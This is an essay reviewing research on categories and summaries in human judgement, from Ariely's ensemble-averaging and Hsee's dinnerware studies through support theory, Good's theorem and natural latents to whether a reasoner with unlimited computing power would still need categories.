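Averages can be accurate even if every individual measurement is poor, because random errors partly cancel out. To check whether this could explain the results, Ariely simulated a viewer who misperceives each spot's size by some percentage but otherwise reasons perfectly. The simulation matched the students' judgements of the average with an error of 12% per spot, but matched their poor memory for individual spots only with an error of 40%. Cancelling errors therefore explain only part of the difference.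 Ariely concluded that the visual system stores a description of the group and discards the individual sizes.

Other experiments, some earlier than Ariely's, found that people can also judge the average orientation, colour, brightness, speed and position of a group of objects, and the average emotional expression of a crowd of faces. People can also remember the average instead of the individual members. They are more likely to think that a spot was in a group if it has the group's average size than if it has the size of an actual member.

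Viewers may not take in every item. *Better than average* argues from experiments and simulations that people could produce the existing results by attending to only some of the objects, though it doesn't rule out true averaging. Ariely's results for the less varied groups are weak evidence against this, because any one spot was within about 8% of the average. In the varied groups, even a viewer with perfect eyesight who picked spots at random would need at least six or seven of the 16 to get an error as low as 12%.

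But a viewer doesn't have to pick at random. Ariely's sizes were evenly spaced and equally common, so anyone who noticed the largest and smallest spots could get close to the average by taking the size midway between them. The students knew roughly what the range was. Lopsided groups would be a better test, because their midpoint can be far from their average. For the nine books and the monitor on a desk, the midpoint between the lightest and heaviest object is 1.7 kg, but the average is 0.5 kg.

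The students saw the spots for only half a second, so forgetting their individual sizes is hardly a failure of reasoning. Ariely suggests that people may need only an average, a range and a few similar facts to find their way around and decide where to look next. People also remember more about an item that catches their eye or that they can name, such as a friend in a crowd.

### Judging a set by its typical member

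Ariely suggested that people may summarise experiences in a similar way, and cited evidence that they judge a painful episode afterwards mainly by its worst and final moments. Such a summary leaves out how long the pain lasted. People may make the same mistake with sets of objects, judging a set by what its members are like and neglecting how many there are.

In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked 104 students to imagine a clearance sale at a store where sets of dinnerware usually cost $30 to $60. One set had eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates, all in good condition. The other had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. The larger set therefore had everything in the smaller one and seven more usable pieces.

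Some students saw only one set, and others saw both. In another of Hsee's studies, 69 students said what they would pay for ice cream on a beach. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, and the other heaped 7 ounces into a 5-ounce cup.

| What students would pay on average | Seen alone | Seen side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Dinnerware, 24 intact pieces | $32.69 | $29.70 |
| Dinnerware, 31 intact and 9 broken pieces | $23.25 | $32.03 |
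| Ice cream, 7 ounces in a small cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| Ice cream, 8 ounces in a large cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |

In both cases, students who saw only one option offered more if it was the one that contained less, but those who saw both offered more for the one that contained more.

A common explanation of the dinnerware result is that people price a set by its average piece. At $32.69 for 24 pieces, an intact piece is worth about $1.36. If broken pieces are worth nothing, the larger set is worth about $42 in total, but its average piece is worth only $1.06, a little over a fifth less than in the smaller set. The students' offers also fell, by 29%, even though the total value rose. The total is the right summary here, because a buyer can use all 31 intact pieces and throw the rest away. Adding a piece worth less than the average lowers the average, but it lowers the total only if the piece has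 a negative value.

Hsee instead proposed that people who see only one option judge it by whatever is easy to evaluate. Few students know whether 31 pieces of dinnerware is a lot, but they all know that broken saucers are bad. On this account, the students compared the number of intact pieces with the size of the set, so their offers again depended on the share of intact pieces. The explanation also covers the ice cream, which has no pieces to average but can be judged by whether it fills its cup. It also predicts that experts will do better, and Hsee expected that people in the ice cream business, who know what 7 ounces is worth, might not make the mistake.

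People can also judge a thing by comparing it with others in its category. In another study, 83 students imagined receiving a farewell gift from a friend. Some read that it was a $45 scarf from a store whose scarves cost $5 to $50, and others that it was a $55 coat from a store whose coats cost $50 to $500. The scarf group rated the friend as more generous, averaging 5.63 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 5.00 for the coat group. Hsee argues that the students judged how expensive the gift was for its category and paid little attention to its actual price.

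Hsee also defended the participants who saw only one set. They didn't know the other existed, so they didn't knowingly prefer the worse option. People also usually use what they buy without an alternative beside it, so Hsee argued that judgements of one option alone may better predict how much they will enjoy it. This defence is reasonable for ice cream but weaker for dinnerware, since the owner of the larger set could throw away the broken pieces and still have the better set.

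The main finding has held up well. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated the studies in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* and described the result as a mostly successful replication. A talk at a 2025 meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, gives the differences for 403 participants in standard deviations, a measure of the usual variation between people. When participants saw only one set of dinnerware, the smaller set's advantage was 0.76, compared with 0.97 in the original. For ice cream it fell from 0.74 to 0.32, and for gifts it rose from 0.70 to 0.99.

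In the replication's side-by-side comparison, the larger dinnerware set's advantage was only 0.09, compared with 0.37 in Hsee's study. Hsee's explanation assumes that people recognise the better set once they can compare the two. If they barely prefer it even then, some of them may dislike owning a set with broken pieces. The talk therefore suggests that the replication may not support Hsee's account of why the effect occurs.

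Surveys about saving birds appear to show people neglecting numbers on a far larger scale. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil (*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, 2010, first published in 1992). Different groups read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so the amount per bird fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent.

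One explanation is that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and offer an amount that reflects how they feel about it. The typical bird is the same in all three versions, so the amount hardly changes. As with the dinnerware, a typical member is the wrong summary for judging the value of the whole group, which also depends on how many members there are.

Valuing every bird equally would have meant raising an offer of $80 for 2,000 birds to $8,000 for 200,000, which few households could afford. But limited budgets don't explain why offers rose by only 10%. A better defence of the respondents is that the questionnaire also gave the birds as a share of the population, which was much less than 1% in the smallest case and about 2% in the largest. Someone who cares about the survival of the species could reasonably see little difference between the two. Respondents may also have been stating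 how much they give to good causes rather than what the birds were worth to them.

The method is controversial. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* explains that such surveys try to measure the value people place on things simply because they exist, and that officials increasingly used them to assess environmental damage. Exxon, which held the copyright on the 1992 report, had a financial interest in showing that the surveys were unreliable, because its tanker had caused a large oil spill in Alaska in 1989. That is a reason to look for independent tests, but it doesn't explain why people answered as they did.

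### Betting on the likeliest category

People often have to make a prediction about something without being sure which category it belongs to. Suppose an usher wants to predict where someone walking into a lecture room will sit. The person has a 60% chance of being a student and a 40% chance of being a lecturer. Students sit at the back 70% of the time and lecturers 10% of the time, and otherwise they sit at the front.

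Murphy, Chen and Ross (2012), in *Reasoning with uncertain categories*, describe the correct method as a form of bet-hedging, in which the reasoner weights each category by its probability:

P(A) = P(A | B) P(B) + P(A | not B) P(not B).

Here A is the prediction, "sits at the back", and B is the more likely category, "student". The chance that the person sits at the back is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.46, so the front is the better guess. An usher who assumes that the person is a student will predict the back with 70% confidence.

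The usher's confidence is too high by 24 percentage points. In general, the error from considering only the likelier category is

P(not B) × [P(A | B) − P(A | not B)].

The error is small if the usher is nearly sure of the category or if both categories lead to similar predictions. If there were a 95% chance that the person is a student, the error would be only 3 percentage points, and the back would be the right prediction.

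In a typical experiment, participants study drawings of coloured shapes, sorted by the child who supposedly drew them. They then learn the shape of a new drawing, such as a square, and predict its colour. If Peter drew most of the squares and Chris drew a few, a good prediction takes both children's colours into account. As *Reasoning with uncertain categories* reports, Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross found in 1994 that people generally didn't do this. Changing the features of the less likely category, here Chris's drawings, had no effect on their predictions.

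A follow-up, *Category-based predictions* (1996), found that people still used only one category when the researchers stressed that the category was uncertain. Participants did use several categories in some cases where the feature they had to predict was associated with the less likely category, but this didn't lead them to do so on later predictions.

These early studies inferred that people ignored a category because changing it made no difference to their answers. A real but small influence could have produced the same result. In *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction*, Murphy and Ross therefore developed a method that shows whether a person used one category or several for each answer, and found that people do combine categories under some conditions. In five further experiments, Murphy and colleagues confirmed that most participants concentrated on the most likely category, but a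 minority consistently gave the correct kind of answer, a difference hidden by averaging over all participants.

When researchers ask for each part of the formula separately, people's final estimates sometimes follow it approximately. This suggests that many people understand how the less likely category affects the answer but don't think of it unprompted. The shortcut halves the number of categories they have to consider, and in daily life they may often be sure enough of the category for the error not to matter. The experiments used simple, artificial categories with deliberately high uncertainty, so they show that people take the shortcut but not how much they usually lose by it.

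### Listing what a category contains

A doctor who has two diagnoses in mind may group all the others as "something else". Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested how this affects the doctor's estimates. They gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a description of a 22-year-old actress with pain in the lower right of her abdomen, and told them that she had exactly one condition. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had the same options plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

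In the short list, "none of the above" includes the three extra diseases, so its probability should equal the combined probability of those three and "none of the above" in the long list. The doctors gave it 50% on average, but the long-list total was 69%. Naming the three extra diseases also lowered the average probability of gastroenteritis from 31% to 16%.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had set out a theory of this effect in *Support Theory* (1994). It holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Tversky and Koehler called listing what a category contains *unpacking* it. If s(H) is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for a description H, the judged probability of H as opposed to an alternative A is

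s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)].

Unpacking H brings more evidence to mind, or makes it more vivid, and so raises s(H). For the Stanford doctors, "none of the above" started at 50%, equal to the two named diseases combined. An increase to 69% corresponds to a rise in its support to about 2.2 times theirs, although the patient's symptoms were the same.

Forgetting isn't the only cause. Redelmeier and colleagues also asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes:

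| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

The physicians' estimates add up to 164%, but they should add up to 100% because one of these outcomes has to happen. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the excess to attention, because each physician considered one outcome in detail and grouped the rest together. Forgetting can't explain it, since every physician knows that a patient might live for five years or for fifteen.

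In Toronto, 149 medical students estimated either the chance that this patient would survive his stay in hospital or the chance that he would die there. The average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, so people don't simply overestimate whatever a question asks about. The effect appeared when one label covered several distinct outcomes, but not when there were only two outcomes described in equal detail.

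Unpacking can also change decisions. Another 148 students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description gave sinusitis as the only example of a possible cause, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did. The effect has also appeared outside medicine, in an experiment with 32 men who had planned searches for lost people. They judged it more likely that someone had left the search area if they first considered five ways it could have happened.

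The best defence of the doctors is that they may have taken the question as a hint, since a researcher who lists appendicitis presumably thinks it is a serious possibility. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute, but point out that the physicians in Tel Aviv knew their colleagues were evaluating the other outcomes. Tversky and Koehler ruled out a hint more directly by selecting the question by chance. Participants took the last digit of their telephone number and estimated the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

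A more detailed description does not necessarily give a more accurate answer. All four groups in Tel Aviv gave estimates above the frequencies in the medical literature. People may assign too little probability to a category such as "something else" and too much to a single outcome considered on its own. Redelmeier and colleagues therefore advise doctors to compare possibilities that are about equally specific, instead of weighing one named disease against everything else.

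Unpacking a category into examples doesn't always raise its judged probability. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) gave 162 students descriptions such as that of Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated the chance that Sarah hates some types of pets, and others the chance that she hates "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets". All three wordings cover the same possibilities.

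Over all the examples, the average estimate was 56.2% for the plain category and 57.3% when the question named a likely member, such as tarantulas. It fell to 44.6% when the question named an unlikely one, such as horses. Reminding students of the unlikely member beforehand, in a list of words to memorise, made no difference. Hadjichristidis and colleagues conclude that people take a category to mean its typical members, so naming a typical one adds nothing and naming an untypical one makes the whole category seem less likely. They used only seven examples, but they had found the same effect before, when students judged "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" less likely than "death from a natural cause".

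The conflict with support theory is narrower than it looks. The physicians estimated each possibility separately, and such estimates can add up to more than people give the category as a whole, whereas Sarah's case involves one estimate for a category with an example attached. Hadjichristidis and colleagues point out that Tversky and a colleague predicted an increase in three cases of this sort but found it in only two.

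Averaging could explain why the estimate falls. In *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, Carlson and Yates (1989) found that people very often judge "A or B" less likely than one of the two events alone, though it can't be. Participants' answers looked as if they had averaged the two likelihoods, and they hadn't misread "A or B" as excluding the case where both happen. For example, if a woman has a 30% chance of being a journalist and a 2% chance of being an estate agent, the chance that she is one or the other must be at least 30%, but the average is 16%. As with the broken saucers, the addition lowers the average but can't lower the correct total.

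Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people average when they judge how well a person or thing fits a description, and add when they think about frequencies. They cite an experiment in which participants read about Linda, an outspoken and socially conscious single woman, and found it more plausible that she was a journalist than that she was "a journalist or a realtor". Participants didn't make this error about a randomly chosen American. In that case they had no description to match and had to think about how many people do each job.

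## Would a reasoner with unlimited computing power still need categories?

People who rely on a summary sometimes misprice dinnerware or misjudge a diagnosis, and the main reason to put up with such errors is that summaries save computation. If computation were free, categories might have no use at all. The argument for this is short:

1. A reasoner calculates a coarse model from a detailed one, so the coarse model can't contain any information that the detailed one lacks.
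2. Extra information never makes a decision worse on average, if it takes no effort to get and use.
3. With unlimited computing power, using the extra detail takes no effort.

If all this is true, the detailed model always does at least as well as the coarse one.

Information theorists know the claim about coarse models as the *data-processing inequality*. If f(X) is any summary of X, and Y is anything else, then

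I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

For example, the kitchen staff can estimate how many cups they will need at least as well from the full seating plan as from the number of occupied chairs.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved the claim about extra information in 1967. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is just as correct given that evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an early form of Good's argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. She imagined a playing card lying face down. Someone who knows only that it came from a full pack gives it a 3/13 chance of being a jack, queen or king. Someone who sees a mark on the back, and knows that a fifth of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings, gives it a 1/5 chance.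 The first person has put the card in a larger category than the second, and each has the right probability for the category they used.

Good's answer was that the extra evidence leads to better decisions. Suppose someone can choose an act j now, or first find out which of several possibilities k is true. Let f(j,k) be the probability of k multiplied by the utility of act j if k is true. Choosing now is worth the largest row total, and finding out first is worth the sum of the largest entries in each column. The theorem follows because

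Σ_k max_j f(j,k) ≥ max_j Σ_k f(j,k).

The visitor on crutches, who can use only chair 1, gives these values:

| | Chair 1 is free | Chair 1 is occupied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the visitor in | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Use the overflow room | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Best act in each case | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |

An usher who has only the count must pick the same row in both cases. Having the list allows a different row for each, which helps unless the same choice is best whatever the list shows.

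Gregory Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes a simpler reason that the statistician L. J. Savage had given in the 1950s: "the person is free to ignore the observation". Good also treated looking up something one already knows as an observation, so the theorem covers an usher who has the list but is thinking of deciding from the count.

All this assumes that information takes no effort to use, which Savage recognized as unrealistic. Taken literally, the theory requires someone betting on a remote digit of π to calculate it, even if the effort outweighs the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking, and suspected that any attempt would lead to paradox.

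### When knowing more does harm

Even free information can harm the person who learns it if other people react. Wheeler takes an example from the economist Martin Osborne. One player can make a safe choice or take one of two gambles, and which gamble pays depends on a fact that neither player knows. Without that knowledge, she plays safe, her opponent cooperates, and each of them gets 2. If she learns the fact and her opponent knows that she has, he can be sure she will take the winning gamble, so he protects himself and she gets at most 1.5.

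Knowledge can also directly make an option less valuable. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who prefers the novel for its suspense. A plot summary would reveal the villain and make the biography the better choice. It is therefore rational not to read the summary, even though it is free.

In another of the essay's cases, a psychologist can tell which of two boxes someone would pick if they had no evidence, and puts a dollar in that box. Someone who just picks a box therefore gets the dollar. A bystander then offers a note that is 90% likely to name the box with the dollar. Anyone who reads the note will follow it, and so can expect only 90 cents.

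Wheeler's last exception concerns people who won't commit to a single probability. Suppose someone puts Germany's chance of winning the next World Cup anywhere between 10% and 90%. A bet pays €1 if a fair coin lands heads and Germany wins, or if it lands tails and Germany doesn't, and loses €1 otherwise. Before the toss, the chance of winning the bet is exactly 50%, whatever Germany's chances are. Once the coin has landed heads, the bet is just a bet on Germany, so the chance of winning it is somewhere between 10% and 90%. The range is the same if the coin lands tails. Someone who judges bets by their worst case would value this one at zero before the toss and at −€0.80 after seeing the coin. They would then pay €0.50 to get out of the bet, so they would rather not see how the coin landed.

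These cases limit Good's theorem, but most of them give little reason to use categories. The reader of the crime novel benefits from not knowing one fact, and wouldn't benefit from grouping villains together. Osborne's game is the exception, because a player who visibly can't tell the two states apart gets 2. This gives her a reason other than saving effort to use a coarse model. But her opponent has to believe that she uses it, which may be hard to arrange if she is known to have unlimited computing power.

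### Too little data

The argument against categories applies when the reasoner already has the facts that categories summarize. Usually a reasoner has to estimate those facts from limited data, and more computing power doesn't provide more data.

Suppose the usher wants to know how long each of the 20 chairs usually stays free after the doors open. The chairs' true averages differ from one another with a variance of 4, measured in squared minutes. On any one evening, a chair's time also varies by chance around its own average, with a variance of 100. The chairs stand in five rows of four, and most of the difference between chairs is a difference between rows, so the variance within a row is only 1. After n evenings, the usher can estimate a chair's average in three ways, with these average squared errors:

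- from that chair's own record: 100/n
- from the average of its row: 1 + 25/n
- from the average of the whole room: 4 + 5/n

The 1 and the 4 come from treating unlike chairs as alike, an error statisticians call *bias*. The terms with n come from chance. They are called the *variance* because they measure how much the estimate would vary if the usher collected the data again. Collecting data on more evenings reduces the variance but not the bias.

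| Evenings of data | Each chair's own record | Row average | Room average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 4.05 |

The room average is best for the first six evenings, the row average is best from then until about the 75th, and treating each chair separately is best after that. A faster computer wouldn't change these numbers.

Mohlin (2014), in *Optimal categorization*, derives the best category size from this trade-off. In the model, a person sees one feature of a new object, assigns the object to a category, and predicts that its other feature will equal the category's average. Categories should be larger when outcomes vary more by chance. They should be smaller when the true average changes more from one kind of object to the next, when the person has more data, and for kinds of object that turn up often. The last result may help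 explain why people draw finer distinctions among things they meet every day. *Categorization and Coordination* contains a similar result for people with few past experiences. Jehiel and Mohlin (2025), in *Categorization in Games*, apply the idea to players who predict each other's behaviour, and require each category to contain enough observations that are sufficiently similar.

The best reply is that an ideal Bayesian, who starts with *prior* probabilities and updates them on all the evidence, gets the same benefit without giving up any detail. If the usher knows roughly how much the chairs differ and how much chance matters, the best estimate combines both records:

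estimate = w × (chair's own average) + (1 − w) × (room average), where w = 4 / (4 + 100/n).

After five evenings, w is 1/6 and the squared error is about 4.3, compared with 5 for the room average alone and 20 for the chair's own record alone. Discarding the chairs' own records never helps the usher, who relies on them more as the data build up and w rises towards 1.

I think this reply refutes the idea that an ideal reasoner must use a coarse model when data are scarce. But the formula still includes the room average. The usher can use evidence from 19 other chairs only by believing beforehand that chairs in the same room are likely to be similar, so the category has become part of the detailed model instead of replacing it.

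Peski argues in *Prior Symmetry, Similarity-Based Reasoning, and Endogenous Categorization* that even ideal reasoners behave as if they categorise. The paper compares two predictors trying to work out, for example, which customers will like which films. One knows the probabilities with which nature assigned everyone's tastes and applies the rules of probability to them. The other doesn't know those probabilities and sorts customers and films into a few large groups with similar records. If there is no reason beforehand to treat one customer or film differently from another, both make the same predictions once they have enough data.

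Peski concludes that people's use of categories is not in itself evidence of bounded rationality. That seems right for predictions, but the result is about what the two predictors do in the long run, and one of them predicts without sorting anything into categories. Peski also accepts that people use categories to save memory, and that this use has more to do with bounded rationality.

### Correcting a noisy memory

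Memory and perception are noisy too, and a category can help to correct them. In 2000, the psychologists Janellen Huttenlocher, Larry Hedges and Jack Vevea proposed that when people don't remember a thing exactly, they combine their memory of it with what they know about its category. Hemmer and Steyvers (2009) describe this as a weighted average that "cleans up" the memory. The mathematics is the same as for the chairs:

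estimate = w × (memory) + (1 − w) × (category average).

The noisier the memory and the more alike the members of the category, the smaller w should be. Suppose someone has been looking at lines that average 136 pixels and remembers the latest one as 200. If the memory is as variable as the lines, the best guess is halfway between, at 168. This biases estimates of long lines down and short lines up, but the average error is smaller than with memory alone. *The influence of categories on perception* (2009) applies similar reasoning to speech. A listener who makes the best use of a noisy sound hears it as closer to a typical vowel than it was, which would explain why people find it hard to tell apart vowels that are close to a typical one.

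Huttenlocher and colleagues tested their theory by asking people to reproduce the fatness of drawn fish, the greyness of squares and the length of lines. The theory predicts that people's answers will vary less when the things they see are more tightly clustered. Duffy and Smith (2017), in *On the Category Adjustment Model*, repeated the line experiment with 41 people. Each person saw 192 lines, one at a time for two seconds, and reproduced them from memory. The table shows the standard deviation of people's errors, in pixels.

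| Lines | Original, tighter cluster | Original, wider spread | Replication, tighter cluster | Replication, wider spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle lengths | 51 | 60 | 30 | 35 |
| Short | 39 | 39 | 21 | 31 |
| Long | 52 | 78 | 40 | 40 |

Both experiments confirmed the prediction in two of the three comparisons, though not the same two. But when Duffy and Smith looked at individual judgements instead of averages, they found that people's answers leaned towards the last few lines they had seen, not towards the average of all the lines so far. People also didn't seem to learn the distribution of lengths as they went along. An average over many trials can't separate these explanations, because the last few lines are a noisy sample of the whole set. Duffy and Smith found the same pull towards recent lines when they reanalysed data from a 2010 study that Duffy had co-written in support of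 the theory.

It is uncertain whether people correct their memories in this way. Doing so would still make sense for anyone whose observations contain noise, including a reasoner with unlimited computing power. Someone with a perfect memory and perfect senses would have nothing to correct. As with the chairs, the correction uses the category together with the individual memory and discards neither.

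### Patterns in the world

Several philosophers think that categories describe something real and so are more than a convenience. Dennett's 1991 essay *Real Patterns* is the best-known statement of this view. He holds that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data more efficient than a list of every item, even if nobody ever finds that description. He illustrates this with pictures of black and white stripes, printed with different amounts of random error.

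Listing every dot in a picture of 900 dots takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of stripes with 1% of the dots wrong, a description can give the rule for the stripes and then list the exceptions, which take about 73 bits. With 10% wrong, the exceptions take about 420 bits. With 50% wrong, they take 900, so the rule saves nothing and the pattern is gone. These bit counts don't depend on who is looking at the picture.

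In the earlier essay *True Believers*, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything a stockbroker does by calculating the physics of the broker's body. They foresee every finger movement the broker makes while ordering shares. Dennett argues that they would still miss something real if they didn't notice that the broker could have placed the same order with countless other movements.

The example is persuasive evidence that the pattern is real, but I am less convinced that the Martians need it. If someone asked them what would have happened had the broker's telephone been out of order, they could also calculate that correctly, particle by particle. They would have to recognise "ordering shares" only if the question used that category.

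The view has a stronger version for things that fall into tight clusters, such as accents. Someone who hears a speaker drop one "r" can often predict how that speaker will pronounce vowels they haven't used yet. If a speaker can have or lack each of 30 pronunciation features, a table with a probability for every combination would need over a billion entries. If there are ten accents, and the features are independent within each accent, 309 numbers are enough: 30 for each accent and nine for how common the accents are.

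A reasoner with unlimited computing power could store and use the full table, but nobody could hear enough speakers to fill it in reliably without assuming that the features have something in common. Besides saving effort, accents make it possible to learn from a few hundred speakers what would otherwise take billions. An ideal Bayesian also gets this advantage only if its prior allows for accents or something equivalent.

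### Whether different minds would find the same categories

If categories exist independently of the reasoner, different reasoners should be able to agree on them. Wentworth and Lorell prove such a result about natural latents, which are summaries that make separate parts of the world independent and that anyone can recover from any one part. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each has concepts that fully explain what the two parts have in common. Alice can be sure that Bob's concepts determine hers, whatever his are, exactly when hers form a natural latent.

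In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. Unless the coin is very nearly fair, both batches almost always give the same answer. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, someone who sees only the second batch is missing, on average, just 0.058 bits of information about the majority in the first. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias is missing at most about 0.12 bits about that majority, even if they have never thought in terms of majorities.

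The proof that Alice needs a natural latent relies on the case where Bob doesn't summarise at all. Bob can use the complete record of the first 1,000 flips as his "concept", because a full record of one part explains everything that it shares with the other. Alice's concept must then be something that Bob can work out from that record alone and, by the same reasoning, from the second record alone. This is exactly the requirement that a natural latent be recoverable from any one part.

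Bob is close to the reasoner without limits. His record contains everything in Alice's category, so the two of them can always translate, but he may never have worked the category out. Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of mind to use natural latents, for two reasons. The first is that a system with limited bandwidth will tend to pass on the smallest adequate summary, but this reason still depends on the system having a limit. The second is that a system may want conclusions that don't depend on any single input. That could matter to a powerful reasoner with unreliable senses, although it could also model the unreliability directly.

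Natural latents don't always exist, though, and the result assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into parts.

One could still object that categories depend on the observer. The physicist Satosi Watanabe put this objection in mathematical form as the *ugly duckling theorem*, which Harnad (2005) explains in *To Cognize is to Categorize*. In a group of two ducklings and a young swan, the ducklings are both yellow, but one duckling and the swan are both to the left of the other duckling. If every way of picking out some of the birds counts as a feature, there are eight possible features, and any two birds share exactly two of them. The swan is then as similar to each duckling as the ducklings are to each other. Likewise, any two of the 20 chairs share 262,144 of the 1,048,576 possible features.

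The theorem shows that similarity requires some features to count for more than others, but the choice of features need not be arbitrary. Yellow down helps predict what a bird will look like next year, while standing on the left doesn't. Someone predicting how an animal moves through water will group dolphins with sharks, while someone interested in how it feeds its young will group them with cows. The observer chooses the question (or payoffs set it, as in the simulations of predators and prey), and the facts then largely determine which grouping works.

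Language models offer one way to see whether a different kind of mind arrives at the same categories as people. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, took 1,049 words in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from psychology experiments of the 1970s. More than 40 models represented each word as a list of numbers, and the researchers used a standard procedure to sort each model's lists into clusters. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, the clusters typically scored about 0.55 against the human categories. BERT-large, a small early model designed to represent text rather than generate it, had one of the best scores, 0.60.

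The models matched people much less well on which members of a category are typical. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin is. For most models, the correlation between people's typicality ratings and the similarity of a member's name to the category name was below 0.2.

Shani and colleagues also scored both sets of categories by adding two quantities, the number of bits a word's category gives about the word and the spread of the words within each category. A lower score means a more efficient compromise between the two. The models' clusters always scored better than the human categories, and Shani and colleagues suggest that human categories serve flexible reasoning instead of pure compression. If so, human categories do more than save space, which would count against the view that they exist only because of our limits.

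But this comparison favoured the models. The procedure that formed their clusters minimises the same spread that the score penalises, and that spread is measured in the models' own representations. Categories that suited human thinking perfectly could therefore still have scored worse. The broad agreement is also less impressive than it would be between minds that had developed separately, because the models learned from text that people wrote. The study covered only models with at most 72 billion parameters and internal representations open to inspection, so it left out the leading closed models.

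### Causes at the right level

Even a reasoner that could predict without categories may need them to explain. In a well-known example from 1992, the philosopher Stephen Yablo describes a pigeon called Sophie that has learned to peck at anything red. She sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle's being red explains this better than its being scarlet, because she would also have pecked at a crimson one. Yablo argues that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, with enough detail to bring the effect about and no more.

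A reasoner with unlimited computing power could predict Sophie's response to every shade separately. But to say what made the difference, it would have to notice that all the shades she pecks at are red. Here the category is the answer itself, rather than a way to reach the answer with less computation. Someone could object that only limited reasoners ask for the answer in this form, since a complete table of shades and responses contains the same information. I don't think this objection is decisive, because it seems reasonable for any reasoner to ask what the cases have in common, but it does mean that the need for the category comes from the question being asked.

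In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues made the bolder claim that a coarse model can contain more causal information than the detailed model underneath it. They called this *causal emergence*. Their measure, *effective information*, is the number of bits a system's starting state provides about its next state when the system is set to each of its possible states with equal probability.

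A room has one chair by the door and seven at the back. At every break, a person at the back moves to one of the seven back chairs at random, while a person by the door stays put. If the starting chair is equally likely to be any of the eight, it provides 0.54 bits of information about the next chair. If the seven back chairs are merged into one category, and "door" and "back" are equally likely, the starting category determines the next one and so provides 1 bit. By this measure, the two-category model is nearly twice as informative as the eight-chair model.

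The two calculations describe different experiments, which explains the apparent conflict with the data-processing inequality. The detailed experiment starts by the door one time in eight, and the coarse one starts there half of the time. If the detailed experiment also starts by the door half of the time, with the other half split equally among the back chairs, it gives 1 bit as well. If the coarse experiment starts by the door one time in eight, it gives 0.54 bits. Critics therefore argue that the extra information comes from changing the experiment and not from the higher level.

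Hoel's later defence compares a coarse model to a good code for sending messages over a noisy line. An experimenter can use the coarse model to find interventions with reliable effects, rather than waste most of their trials on moving people between the back chairs. But a reasoner with unlimited computing power could find the same experiment by searching the detailed model, so causal emergence doesn't give it a reason to prefer the coarse one.

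### Remembering everything

Jorge Luis Borges made a famous case against living without categories in a short story about Funes, a young man who falls off his horse and afterwards remembers every moment of his life in full. Funes gives each number its own unrelated name and can't see the point of counting. It puzzles him that people call a dog by the same name from one moment to the next. The narrator remarks that to think is to forget differences.

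Harnad argues that a true Funes would be even worse off than Borges imagined. He couldn't speak, because every word picks out a category, and he couldn't recognise even a single dog, because that means ignoring how it looks different each time he sees it. Harnad compares him with a real man, S., whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied. S. could memorise long strings of numbers after hearing them once, but he had trouble following novels because a description would bring back a scene he had witnessed, and he would get lost in the memory. He also struggled with abstract ideas and ordinary generalisations.

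Funes, though, has unlimited memory, not unlimited computing power. He stores every detail and does almost nothing with it. An usher with a perfect list of the chairs can count the free ones whenever a party of four arrives, then consult the list again for a visitor on crutches. Funes can't do the counting. His trouble, and perhaps some of S.'s, comes from being unable to ignore details when they don't matter, rather than from having them available.

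Whether the usher with the perfect list needs categories depends partly on what counts as a category. Harnad defines categorising as responding in the same way to the same kind of thing. An usher who can only send a party in or turn it away has two responses to 1,048,576 possible arrangements of the room, and so must respond to many of them alike. By that definition even an usher with unlimited computing power has categories, but they may just result from working out the best response to each arrangement, which doesn't require grouping the arrangements first.

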